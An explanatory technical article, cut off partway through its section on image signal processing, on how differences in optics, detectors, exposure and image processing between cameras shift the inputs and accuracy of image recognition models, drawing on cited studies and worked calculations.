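# How camera and detector differences affect image recognition models

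## What can differ between two cameras of the same kind?

A recognition model is a trained model that detects, classifies or identifies objects in images. Its input is an array of numbers that depend on both the camera and the scene. Cameras are grouped by sensing modality, the physical kind of sensing they use. Visible-light cameras mostly record reflected light, while thermal infrared cameras record the heat radiation that objects give off. A model trained on colour photographs would be expected to fail on thermal images unless it is adapted. Less obviously, it can also fail when one colour camera is replaced with another, even if the scene stays the same.

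The imaging chain consists of the optics, detector, electronics and processing between the scene and the model's input. A change anywhere in the chain alters the statistics of the images, which causes a distribution shift, a mismatch between the data the model receives in use and its training and test data. Weather, season and unfamiliar vehicle types also cause distribution shifts, and some of these often change along with the camera.

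### From the scene to a recorded pixel

Light first passes through a lens, and every lens loses some contrast in fine detail. Optical engineers describe this loss with the modulation transfer function (MTF), the fraction of scene contrast that survives at each spatial frequency, or fineness of detail. Two lenses with the same focal length can have different MTFs, and one of them may be slightly out of focus. Lenses also bend straight lines, darken the corners of the image and focus different colours in different places (chromatic aberration). *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Deep Vision for Real and Synthetic Data* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018) imitates chromatic aberration by scaling and shifting the colour channels against one another, which leaves coloured fringes along edges.

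Filters determine which wavelengths reach each element of the detector. Two colour cameras with different filter dyes give different red, green and blue values for the same paint.

The detector turns photons into electrons, and the fraction it converts varies with its design and with the wavelength. Photons arrive at random, so their count fluctuates even under steady light. This shot noise follows the same law in every camera, but read noise, which the readout electronics add, differs from design to design. The signal that builds up in darkness also differs between designs, and it grows with exposure time and temperature. The elements of a single detector respond unequally to the same input, which produces fixed-pattern noise that stays in place from frame to frame. Thermal cameras need non-uniformity correction (NUC), a per-pixel gain and offset adjustment, to remove this noise. Manufacturers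 usually quote these cameras' sensitivity as a noise-equivalent temperature difference (NETD), the scene temperature difference that produces a signal equal to the camera's noise.

An analogue-to-digital converter next turns voltages into whole numbers, with 256 possible levels for an 8-bit camera and 1,024 for a 10-bit one. Anything brighter than the top level receives the top value. A detector's dynamic range is the ratio of the largest signal it can record to the smallest it can tell from noise. The image signal processor (ISP), which can be hardware or software, then turns the raw detector values into a finished image, which is usually compressed and resized.

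One line covers the chain as far as the raw value of pixel $i$:

$$y_i = Q\big[\,\mathrm{clip}\big(g_i\,(h * s)_i + o_i + n_i\big)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the light from the scene as a perfect lens would project it. The blur $h$ is the small spot that the real optics make from a single point of light, and convolution ($*$) applies this blur to every point of the scene. The gain $g_i$ converts light into grey levels and combines the effects of exposure time, filter, conversion efficiency and amplification. The offset $o_i$ is the pixel's value in the dark. The noise $n_i$ changes with every exposure and includes shot noise, which grows with the signal, and read noise, which does not. Clipping limits the result to between 0 and $2^k-1$ for a $k$-bit camera, and $Q$ rounds it to a whole number. Fixed-pattern noise is the variation in $g_i$ and $o_i$ from pixel to pixel, so it has no separate symbol.

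Apart from the blur term, this formula is a condensed form of the linear camera model in Standard 1288 of the European Machine Vision Association, or EMVA (2021). The standard specifies how manufacturers should measure gain, noise, saturation and non-uniformity so that buyers can compare data sheets. EMVA excludes cameras that fill in missing colours, denoise or sharpen from the linear model, because these steps make neighbouring pixels depend on one another. According to *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras*, a simple linear model without preprocessing is no longer enough for a growing number of cameras, and EMVA has added a more general procedure for them. The formula is therefore best read as a description of raw data. The recognition model receives $x = P(y)$, where $P$ is the processing, which is often non-linear and sometimes depends on what the picture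 contains.

### Why a model comes to depend on the device

Training adjusts a model until its errors on the training images are small. The model can learn any pattern that reduces those errors, including patterns caused by the lens.

In some cameras, chromatic aberration shrinks one colour channel, commonly green, toward the image centre relative to the others, so the colour separation in a patch reveals where on the lens its light came through. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict which of eight neighbouring positions one patch of a photograph had held relative to another, a task meant to make it learn what objects look like. To block shortcuts, they left a gap of about half a patch between the two and jittered the positions by up to 7 pixels, but the network still learned to use the aberration.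 To confirm this, they trained a network to predict the absolute position of a single patch. On the tenth of images where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Suppressing the green–magenta colour difference, a change hardly any human viewer would notice, raised the error to 0.321.

Traces of this kind also appear in current general-purpose networks. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 visual encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numeric features for other models to use. They blanked out the central 95% of each photograph to remove most of the subject matter, then trained a simple classifier to name the camera's manufacturer from the features. With nine manufacturers, chance is about 11%. Every encoder of the type trained to match images with captions exceeded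 20%, and some passed 30%. This is far from reliable identification, but the encoders were not trained to tell cameras apart, and most of the picture was missing. Image processing left a much stronger trace. With the best encoders, the classifier could identify the amount of compression, sharpening or resizing with over 80% accuracy.

Ramos and colleagues tested when a processing trace in the features harms recognition by labelling each test image according to its nearest neighbours among the training images. When all the training images had been processed differently from the test image, accuracy typically fell only a little. For some encoders, it fell sharply when images of the wrong class shared the test image's compression and images of the right class did not. Similarly, if one camera supplied most of the training pictures of one vehicle type, a model may learn to identify the vehicle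 by traces of the camera, and testing on a set with the same imbalance will not reveal the problem.

Sensitivity also varies between networks. In these classification tests, the least affected were self-supervised encoders trained with heavy random distortion of the images. When Ramos and colleagues added such distortion to the training of a caption-matching model, its features carried less information about how an image was processed and which camera took it.

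### Lost information and changed appearance

Two cameras of the same kind can differ in gain. If the second camera's gain is a tenth higher, a reading of 100 becomes 110 and 150 becomes 165. A model trained on the old values may make errors on the new ones, but no information is lost, so rescaling or some retraining can correct the errors. Information is lost when readings exceed the camera's maximum, which is 255 for an 8-bit camera. Two surfaces that would read 270 and 310 are both recorded as 255, and no model can distinguish them from the recorded image. Reducing the gain by a fifth before the exposure would preserve the difference, with readings of 216 and 248.

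In practice, it matters whether a difference between two cameras destroys information or mostly changes the image's appearance. Clipping and coarse rounding destroy information, and detail too fine for the pixels is lost. Differences in colour balance, overall brightness and mild geometric distortion mostly change appearance. The effect of blur depends on how much contrast remains. If the optics reduce contrast only somewhat, sharpening can restore the detail, though it also amplifies noise. If the remaining contrast is far below the noise, sharpening doesn't help. Carlson and colleagues make a similar distinction between customary training distortions, such as small colour shifts and mirroring, and sensor effects that remove information. They warn that attempts to correct for these sensor effects may add invented detail to the restored image.

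In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them with a single camera, turning the lamps on or off and varying the sensitivity, shutter and aperture settings. Some of the photographs lost essential visual features and were of no practical use for prediction. Baek and colleagues write that the results of any later processing are "fundamentally bounded" by the electrical signal the sensor produced.

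When a new camera changes the appearance of images, the easiest fix is recalibration, which means resetting the model's operating threshold or rescaling its scores without retraining. A detector scores each candidate object and reports those above the threshold. If the new camera lowers all scores by a similar amount, the model misses objects that it still ranks correctly, and recalibration recovers them. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) helps to identify this situation because it measures how well scores rank positives above negatives over all thresholds, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 being chance. An unchanged AUC with a lower detection rate suggests that the threshold no longer suits the scores. A lower AUC is harder to interpret because an unfamiliar appearance and a real loss of information can both cause it. Training a new model on plenty of images from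 the new camera helps to separate these causes, since any remaining shortfall is probably in the data.

### Two units, two models, one update

"A different camera" can mean three things, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

Two cameras of the same model share a design, but small manufacturing imperfections give each detector its own pattern of pixel gains, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). Forensic examiners use this pattern as a fingerprint because lens distortion and similar traces can distinguish makes and models but not individual units of the same model (*Beyond PRNU*, 2021). *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) describes large-scale evidence that units differ, from the study that standardised the method for court use with 1,053,580 Flickr images from roughly 6,896 cameras of 150 models.

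It is much less clear how this fingerprint affects recognition. The fingerprint is faint. *PRNU-Bench* (Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu, 2025) extracts it by subtracting a denoised copy from each photograph and averaging what remains over several photographs. Conventional fingerprint matching typically needs more than 50 photographs for the best accuracy. Shrinking an image suppresses part of the pattern, and many recognition models shrink their input. PRNU alone therefore probably rarely changes a visible-light model's answer, though none of this forensic work measured recognition accuracy. The fingerprint is also not always unique. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020) raises the possibility that heavy processing in recent phones adds artefacts common to many units, and *Forensic Camera Identification* cites a study in which the method, tested on a Fujifilm X-T30, correctly rejected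 only 0.8% of images from other X-T30s.

Between two camera models or two makers, everything in the formula can differ at once, and so can $P$. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) compared five phones from five manufacturers. Each phone photographed the same images on a screen, and one fixed classifier labelled the photographs. Its accuracy was similar on all five phones, between 59% and 64%, but for 14 to 17% of the images it was right on at least one phone's photograph and wrong on at least one other's. Such disagreement was much less common among photographs from a single phone, but it did occur. The classifier labelled two shots of a water bottle, taken one second apart by a phone that nobody had touched, as "water bottle" and "bubble".

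An update to one device is a narrower change. New software normally changes only $P$, unless it also adjusts exposure control or gain. A new detector behind the old lens changes $g$, $o$, $n$ and the clipping point, and usually requires new processing too. Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) formalize the software case in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*. The old processing turns raw data $y$ into $P(y)$, and the new processing turns the same data into $\tilde P(y)$. The scenes and their correct labels stay the same, but the joint distribution of images and labels shifts. Anyone who has kept the raw data can run both versions and compare the results image by image. As Oala and colleagues acknowledge, their method does not cover changes of lens or sensor, which require new pictures.

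Cidon and colleagues cite reports that phones sold as one model may contain different image signal processors (ISPs), so two phones with the same product name can differ in the way that two different models would.

### Why the scenes have to stay the same

Most published comparisons between cameras are really comparisons between datasets or sites. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, trained a car detector on 3,000 images from one of three driving collections (KITTI, Berkeley Deep Drive and Cityscapes) and tested it on the others. The detector trained on KITTI did well on KITTI images and poorly on the others, while the one trained on Berkeley images, which come from a variety of cameras, transferred well. The variety of cameras may not be the reason, because the collections also differ in their streets and in how many cars the images contain (11,671 in the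 KITTI sample, 31,384 in the Berkeley one). Their labelling rules also differed until Liu and colleagues applied KITTI's minimum object size.

Matching the scenes in two datasets makes it easier to attribute a difference in performance to the cameras, but it doesn't rule out other causes. KITTI and Cityscapes were both filmed from cars, in cities not far apart, at similar times of day and in similar weather. Carlson and colleagues still found visible differences between the images, with more blur and over-exposure in KITTI and a distinct colour cast in Cityscapes. On KITTI test images, a detector trained on 2,975 KITTI images reached an average precision of 79.1, compared with 62.7 for one trained on the same number of Cityscapes images. The cameras surely account for some of that 16-point difference, but it is impossible to tell how much from this result alone.

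A paired test removes the problem by using both devices to image the same scenes. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the model's results on scene $j$ with cameras A and B, the test uses the differences $b_j - a_j$. The scene's difficulty affects both terms, so it largely cancels. Pairing also reveals disagreements that don't show up in average accuracy. Suppose that, out of 1,000 scenes, the model gets 80 right only with camera A and 70 right only with camera B. The accuracies differ by one percentage point, but switching cameras changes whether the model is right on 15% of the scenes. The five phones showed the same pattern.

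Ramos and colleagues collected 730 pairs of photographs outside the laboratory. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a phone released in 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. The task was to find a photograph's partner among distractors. An encoder could do this almost perfectly when the distractors came from the other type of camera, yet fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the query. Because the subject was identical within each pair, content cannot explain the drop. The age gap between the two groups makes this a strong contrast, and successive models from one maker might differ far less.

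Paired photographs are useful for comparing cameras only if the pairing is exact. Croitoru and colleagues had every device photograph the same office, because a method could otherwise learn to tell holiday pictures of Rome from pictures of a New York office and appear to be recognising cameras. Exposure must be matched just as carefully, because changing the settings on a single camera can have a large effect. Each device must also take repeat shots, so that ordinary frame-to-frame noise isn't mistaken for a difference between cameras. Photographing a screen is convenient, but it limits the test to the brightness range and detail that the screen can show.

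Simulation can keep the scene fixed while the camera changes. Liu and colleagues rendered street scenes by tracing light rays, varying only the simulated camera, and found that pixel size by itself affected how well a detection model carried over from one camera to another. Adding artificial noise to finished photographs takes less work and is far more common. Oala and colleagues object that this may produce images no camera could have taken, because real noise enters before the camera processes the image, and the processing then alters the noise along with everything else.

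## How do noise, optics and dynamic range change what a model recognises?

How much a camera's noise matters depends on how much light a pixel has collected. Suppose that a pixel collects $S$ electrons during an exposure and that the readout electronics add noise of $r$ electrons. Photon arrivals follow a Poisson distribution, so the shot noise is $\sqrt{S}$. Read noise is independent of shot noise, which means that their squares add, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

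$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{S}{\sqrt{S + r^2}}$$

The formula leaves out dark current, the signal that builds up in darkness.

If camera A has a read noise of 5 electrons and camera B has a read noise of 2, their signal-to-noise ratios at a daylight signal of 1,000 electrons are about 31.2 and 31.6. Few models would behave differently on the two. At a night signal of 20 electrons, the ratios are about 3.0 and 4.1. Cameras that match by day can therefore differ at night, and a buyer who tests only in daylight will miss the difference.

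The gap matters most for small, faint objects. Suppose a vehicle panel is 10% brighter than its background. At 1,000 electrons, the difference is 100 electrons and the noise is about 32, so the panel is detectable in a single pixel. At 20 electrons, the difference is only 2 electrons, while the noise is 6.7 in camera A and 4.9 in camera B. Averaging over $n$ pixels reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the difference reaches three times the noise after averaging about 101 pixels with camera A and 54 with camera B. A distant panel that covers 70 pixels would reach this threshold only with camera B, while a nearby one would reach it with both. This calculation is idealised, since a trained network may average less well, but it explains why average accuracy over a test set of large objects can hide the difference between the cameras.

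Noise can greatly reduce a trained detector's score, and the effect differs between detectors. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one version of an infrared object detector scored 77.6 on clean images, 52.5 with defocus blur, 28.1 with simulated Gaussian noise and 15.7 with simulated shot noise. Another version scored lower on clean images (65.5) and much lower with defocus blur (25.3), but higher with Gaussian noise (31.2) and shot noise (25.3). The best model for a noisy camera may therefore not be the best one for a camera with a soft lens. The sizes of these drops depend on noise levels chosen by the benchmark's designers, so they do not predict the loss on any particular camera.

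### Saturation, bit depth and exposure

A pixel can hold only so many electrons, a limit that engineers call its full-well capacity. Once the pixel is full, more light changes nothing, and the area is saturated. If both cameras have a full well of 10,000 electrons, their dynamic ranges are

$$20\log_{10}\frac{10{,}000}{5} \approx 66\ \text{dB} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 20\log_{10}\frac{10{,}000}{2} \approx 74\ \text{dB}$$

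These figures correspond to brightness ratios of 2,000 to 1 and 5,000 to 1. Both cameras saturate at the same brightness, so camera B's extra 8 dB only extends its range into darker areas. This would help with a vehicle parked under trees on a sunny day, but it wouldn't recover detail in a sunlit white roof that has already saturated.

The converter that follows the detector can remove this advantage. An 8-bit converter that spreads its levels evenly over 10,000 electrons has one level for every 39 electrons. A signal of 20 electrons falls about halfway between levels 0 and 1, and the output hardly depends on which of the two detectors produced it. A 12-bit converter has one level for about every 2.4 electrons, so the difference in read noise remains in the output. Many cameras record at high bit depth and compress the brightness range before they output 8 bits, so the result depends on the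 compression curve as well as the detector.

Exposure control determines which part of the scene falls inside the available range. If camera A keeps its shutter open twice as long, the 20 electrons become 40 and the ratio rises from 3.0 to 5.0, but a surface that gave 6,000 electrons now saturates the detector. A longer exposure also smears moving objects. Opening the aperture collects more light too, but narrows the zone of sharp focus. Raising the amplification, which photographers call ISO, brightens the picture without collecting more light. Two cameras with identical detectors but different exposure programs can therefore give a model quite different images of the same scene.

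### Lens blur, pixel size and the edges a model uses

The MTF makes it possible to treat blur one cause at a time, because the MTFs of the separate parts multiply. Diffraction sets the limit for a perfect lens. Light waves spread at the edge of the aperture, and this spreading removes all contrast at spatial frequencies above $1/(\lambda N)$, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $N$ the f-number, the focal length divided by the aperture's diameter. Each pixel then averages the light that falls on its own area, the detector footprint. For a square pixel of width $p$, this averaging multiplies the contrast at frequency $f$ by

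$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi p f)}{\pi p f}\right|$$

Pixels spaced $p$ apart can represent detail only up to a frequency of $1/(2p)$, the Nyquist frequency. If the lens passes finer detail, that detail appears as false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing.

With light of 0.5 micrometres and pixels 4 micrometres wide, the Nyquist frequency is 125 cycles per millimetre. At that frequency the pixel footprint preserves 64% of the contrast and a perfect lens at f/4 preserves 68%, so about 44% remains. A perfect lens at f/16 preserves none, so the finest detail the pixels could have recorded is lost. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla, 2019) describes this balance with a single number, the optical $Q = \lambda N / p$, which is 0.5 for the f/4 lens and 2 for the f/16 lens. A low $Q$ gives sharper images with less noise, but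 below a certain point it also causes aliasing. A detector with smaller pixels raises $Q$ even when the lens stays the same.

Real lenses add aberrations, which are departures of the light wave from the shape that would focus to a point. Astigmatism stretches the blur spot in one direction, and coma gives it a tail on one side. The spot usually varies with colour and from the centre of the image to its edge. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) point out in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* that mass-produced lenses vary within their production tolerances and that thermal expansion can change a lens in use. Two lenses of the same design, or one lens on a cold and a hot day, may therefore blur images differently.

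Recognition models rely heavily on edges and textures, which consist largely of fine detail. A softer lens weakens this detail, starting with the finest. A sharper lens may not help a model trained on softer images, because it strengthens fine texture beyond what those images contained and may introduce aliasing. The survey *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) includes an experiment in which a simulated three-element lens reduced average precision, a summary of a detector's hits and false alarms, from 61% to between 54% and 55% on 10,000 driving images. In another experiment in the survey, however, an optical error of half a wavelength raised average precision in most cases across six detection models, possibly because mild blur can suppress noise and distracting texture.

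Müller and colleagues tested whether the shape of the blur matters or only its amount. They computed blur spots for eight kinds of aberration at five strengths and matched each in size to the plain disk that robustness tests usually use to imitate defocus. They did the matching by comparing MTF curves in four directions and measures of image similarity. They then blurred the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and tested 70 classifiers on them. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, lost almost 65 percentage points of accuracy at the strongest astigmatism, and a version trained with heavy image distortion lost 52. Whole images from real cameras would rarely be so blurred, and Müller and colleagues call these strengths an upper bound. They add that a pedestrian only tens of pixels in size may be affected this badly.

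Accuracy also depended on the shape of the blur spot, and the classifiers' ranking changed from one shape to another. The MTF measures how much contrast survives at each frequency but not how far the detail shifts sideways, so it cannot distinguish every pair of spots. The spots were only approximately matched for the amount of blur, so small remaining differences may explain some of the variation. Even so, similar MTF figures on two data sheets are weak evidence that recognition will be similar. In a smaller experiment with 100 classes, Müller and colleagues applied these blurs to a classifier's training images and raised its accuracy on blurred pictures by 21.7 points on average. Much of the original loss must therefore have come from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance rather than from missing detail.

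### What real photographs show about exposure

Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES, a collection of about 202,000 photographs of pictures shown on a screen. They drew these from 200 ImageNet classes and kept half of the pictures for testing. They photographed each test picture with the room lamps on and again with them off. Under each lighting, they used 27 combinations of ISO (250 to 16,000), shutter time (1/4 to 1/1000 of a second) and aperture (f/5 to f/16), and took five more shots with automatic exposure.

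A screen emits its own light, which limits the influence of the room lamps. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limitation with ImageNet-ES Diverse, a set of 192,000 photographs of subjects that only reflect light. The photographs were made from 1,000 of the earlier source pictures, under six lighting arrangements and with the same 27 manual settings. The table gives the percentage of images that five models classified correctly. OpenCLIP-h is a large model trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2-g has 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 142 million images.

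| Model | Original pictures | ImageNet-ES, automatic exposure | ImageNet-ES, average of manual settings | ImageNet-ES, best manual setting | Diverse, automatic exposure | Diverse, average of manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 | 21.8 | 14.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
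| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

Large pretrained models lost much less accuracy than small ones, but DINOv2-g still fell by 10 points under automatic exposure on ImageNet-ES and by 32 on the Diverse set. EfficientNet-B0, a small model for mobile devices, scored 83.8% with the best manual setting, while OpenCLIP-h, which has about 120 times as many parameters, scored 79.1% with automatic exposure. No fixed setting worked everywhere. Switching the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure and by as much as 18.2 points at some manual settings.

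In these figures, the best setting was known only in hindsight, and some of the manual settings are more extreme than any sensible operator would choose. A bright screen in a dark room is also difficult for an exposure meter to handle, which may be why automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for the smaller models on ImageNet-ES but better for every model on the Diverse set. Both data sets vary the settings of one camera, so they measure how much exposure can matter but not how much two particular cameras would differ.

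The 2025 study includes a hindsight test of how much of the loss a model could recover, which counts a scene as correct if the model was right on at least one of the 27 manual shots. Averaged over twelve models, accuracy on this test was 95.4% on ImageNet-ES and 77.3% on the Diverse set. The ImageNet-ES figure is higher than the 90.7% that the same models scored on the original pictures, which shows that 27 attempts leave room for lucky guesses. A practical version of the idea, called Lens, takes all the shots and keeps the one on which the model is most confident. It raised average accuracy from 59.8% under automatic exposure to 85.6% on ImageNet-ES, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on the Diverse set. The 27 shots took 2.41 seconds, which would be too long for a fast-moving target. For EfficientNet-B0, taking only the 18 quickest shots cut this to 0.16 seconds without lowering accuracy on ImageNet-ES,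 but accuracy on the Diverse set dropped from 39.6% to 31.4%.

*Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared changing the exposure with adapting the model after the picture is taken. CLIP, another model that learned from captioned images, classified 87.6% of the original pictures correctly, but only 49.0% of the automatically exposed pictures in ImageNet-ES and 37.7% of those in the Diverse set. The best of nine adaptation methods, which leave the network's main weights unchanged, reached 58.2% and 41.7%. Adding artificial changes in brightness and colour to these methods mostly made them slightly worse. Im and colleagues also selected several of the 27 manual exposures by how closely their features resembled those of ordinary ImageNet pictures. Combining the predictions from these exposures by vote raised accuracy to 87.9% and 67.3%.

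Im and colleagues attribute the failure of the adaptation methods to information that the camera never recorded. This is surely right for saturated or nearly black images, but less certain for the rest, since these methods might fail on images that a retrained network could still recognise. In the 2024 study, Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures and on a mixture in which half were real photographs from their test room, leaving out those too distorted to identify. Accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose from 49.6% to 55.8%, still 30 points short of the accuracy on the original pictures. A larger and more varied training set might close more of the gap, but the small gain fits the view that many of these photographs lack the necessary detail.

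The same experiment casts doubt on the common practice of testing robustness with ImageNet-C, a set of pictures with digitally added noise, blur and similar faults. When Baek and colleagues added strong digital distortions to the training of ResNet-50, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on the real photographs. A supplier's good results under simulated noise therefore don't show that the model will tolerate a real camera's bad exposures.

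### Warning scores that miss bad images

An operator could tolerate some of these failures if the system flagged the images that caused them. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to do this by giving each image a score that should drop when the image is unlike the training data. Baek and colleagues tested five of them on ImageNet-ES with EfficientNet-B0 as the classifier. They counted a detector as correct when it accepted images that the classifier labelled correctly and rejected those that it mislabelled.

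The newer methods' scores followed accuracy less closely than those of the oldest method, which uses the probability that the classifier assigns to its top answer. ViM, the best of the five at detecting unfamiliar kinds of objects, gave high scores to many photographs taken at settings where accuracy was close to zero, and so accepted images that the classifier could not recognise. Baek and colleagues suggest that research on these detectors has focused on new object types and may have made them worse at handling changes in image quality. A detector that reliably flags an unknown type of vehicle may therefore fail to flag images with the wrong exposure or, plausibly, poor-quality images from a new sensor.

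Both Baek and colleagues in the 2025 study and Im and colleagues warn that a model can be confidently wrong about a degraded image. This is a weakness for Lens, which depends on plain confidence. A drop in confidence after a camera change is a useful warning, but steady confidence does not prove that the model is still accurate.

### Do specifications for human observers predict machine performance?

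Military buyers have long compared imaging systems by what a trained person can do with the picture. The Johnson criteria specify how many resolvable line pairs must fit across a target before an observer can detect or identify it. Their successor, the TTP metric, measures how far the target's contrast exceeds the minimum an observer can perceive through the system, summed over all spatial frequencies. Both depend on the MTF. The US Army's night-vision laboratory distributes the Night Vision Integrated Performance Model (NV-IPM), a program for such calculations. Engineers in Germany use a range model called TRM4. Its central quantity for thermal cameras is the smallest temperature difference at which an observer can make out a four-bar pattern.

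For aerial and satellite images, analysts use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 for useless images to 9 for images that show objects of centimetre size. The fifth version of the General Image Quality Equation, as Jaffe and colleagues give it, predicts the rating from three measurements:

$$\mathrm{NIIRS} = A_0 + A_1\log_{10}\mathrm{GSD} + A_2\left[1-\exp\frac{A_3}{\mathrm{SNR}}\right]\log_{10}\mathrm{RER} + A_4\log_{10}(\mathrm{RER})^4 + \frac{A_5}{\mathrm{SNR}}$$

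GSD is the width of one pixel on the ground, RER measures edge sharpness, and the constants $A_0$ to $A_5$ come from fitting the equation to ratings by human analysts. The terms describe only the image, so the equation cannot account for what the observer has seen before. An analyst who has worked with one camera for years can usually read pictures from another, but a trained model may fail on pictures from a new camera even when they are sharper and less noisy. The equation would still predict an improvement in that case.

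Jaffe and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compared this equation with the performance of neural networks. They took 1,000 satellite images of each of 35 kinds of sites and facilities and recomputed them as if different sensors had captured them. For each simulated sensor, they trained a new network and tested it on images from that sensor. They concluded that human and machine interpretability differ significantly, whereas the networks' performance was largely consistent across a range of conditions. The comparison with humans is limited because it relies on equations and quality scores rather than new trials with observers, and because most of the simulated sensors had a $Q$ below 1, while the equation assumes a $Q$ between 1 and 2. Retraining for every sensor also removes the mismatch between training and test images, so the study helps much more with deciding which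 sensor to build than with predicting whether an existing model will still work after a change of sensor.

In *Investigations Into Image Interpretability For Machine Learning*, a briefing for the US Army, Taylor, Noboa and colleagues (2023) state that NIIRS measures human perception, which differs from machine performance. They call for a standard measure of image quality for machine learning. Their measure of performance falls with every false alarm, and they found that background clutter affects the false-alarm rate, but the image-quality equation has no term for clutter. In the 2025 study by Baek and colleagues, a ResNet-50 classified 63.9% to 66.5% of images correctly under three of the lighting arrangements when Lens chose the exposure, although people may struggle to make out detail in those images. With automatic exposure or settings chosen to suit human viewers, accuracy was between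 20% and 48.6%. No panel of observers rated the images, so the gap between human and machine preference is only an impression.

Differences between models also make it harder to rely on a single quality figure. *A comparative analysis of optical sensor artifacts across neural network-based ATR algorithms* (Davidson, 2024) examined automatic target recognition (ATR) in images from space-based cameras with calibration faults, including random scaling factors and random pixel failures. According to the abstract, RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, withstood these faults better than three convolutional detectors, YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN. The advantage was clearest for large objects such as container ships and tankers. The abstract gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown, and it does not establish that RT-DETR would also do better on small targets. If the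 ranking holds, the seriousness of a given calibration error could depend on the detector.

A simpler test, triangle orientation discrimination (TOD), might predict how object detectors respond to blur and noise. In TOD, an observer or a classifier decides which of four ways a small triangle points. Wegner and Keßler (2024), in *Comparison for thermal imager performance assessment*, tested whether TOD classifiers and YOLO object detectors would rate thermal imagers alike. They degraded pictures of triangles and object-detection image databases in the same ways, simulating blur from different imager apertures and detector sizes and adding Gaussian noise. The abstract gives no results, but in the abstract of a follow-up, *Thermal imager performance evaluation with recorded infrared images*, Wegner, Wiehn and Keßler (2025) report that the two kinds of model had shown "similar performance drops"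 under equivalent noise, blur and subsampling.

This agreement is encouraging for anyone who needs a quick laboratory test, because a TOD classifier is small and fast. It does not validate models of human vision, because the comparison was only between neural networks. It also comes from simulated blur and noise, so it does not show that the networks would agree for cameras that differ in their image processing. In the follow-up, Wegner and colleagues projected infrared scenes onto real imagers and ranked the imagers by each kind of model, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the rankings agreed. They also write that there is no standard method yet for evaluating thermal imagers whose output goes to an algorithm. In a separate abstract, Wegner, Pérez and Keßler describe networks that estimate the four-bar threshold from simulated camera images. Such a network could save time in the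 laboratory, but it still predicts what a human observer would perceive.

The physical half of the older models is still useful. NV-IPM can generate images as well as calculate ranges, and Jaffe and colleagues cite work in which engineers used it to design a camera around a face-recognition algorithm. The same approach would suit target recognition. Engineers could simulate the blur, noise and sampling of the old and new cameras, then run the recognition model on both sets of images instead of using the formula for the human eye. The result would apply only to that model and to the differences the simulator includes.

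## How much of the difference between two cameras comes from their image processing?

Two cameras with the same lens and detector can give a recognition model different inputs because their image signal processors (ISPs) convert raw data into images differently. Researchers can isolate this effect by processing the same raw data with different settings.

### From raw values to a finished picture

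The raw data from a colour camera is a single grid of numbers. In most cameras, a mosaic of filters called the Bayer pattern covers the detector, so each pixel measures only red, green or blue. Most raw values lie within a small part of the range, and the colour channels differ markedly, as *ILLRAW* (2026) shows in a comparison of raw and finished images. A typical ISP then changes these values in about eight stages.

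Black-level correction lowers all pixel values by a constant, the value that a pixel gives in complete darkness. Later stages can magnify an error in this step. If the subtraction leaves an offset of 1% of full scale, the usual gamma curve raises it to about 13%, and black shadows turn grey.

Denoising averages each pixel with its neighbours. The bilateral filter, a common method, gives little weight to neighbours with very different values, so strong edges survive. Flat areas become smoother, but faint texture disappears along with the noise.

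White balance multiplies each colour channel by its own gain, so that a grey surface has equal red, green and blue values whatever the colour of the light. The gain widens the spread of the channel's values and amplifies its noise. If the camera estimates the colour of the light incorrectly, the picture keeps a colour cast.

Demosaicing fills in the two colours that each pixel did not measure, so two-thirds of the colour values in the picture are estimates. Simple interpolation blurs fine patterns. Edge-aware methods preserve more detail but sometimes estimate the direction of an edge incorrectly.

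Colour correction converts the detector's own colours to standard ones by mixing the channels. The new red value might be

$$R' = 1.6R - 0.4G - 0.2B$$

The coefficients add up to 1, so greys stay grey. But if the three channels have equal and independent noise, the noise in red grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.6^2+0.4^2+0.2^2} \approx 1.7$. A detector whose colour filters overlap more needs larger coefficients, which make its finished colours noisier.

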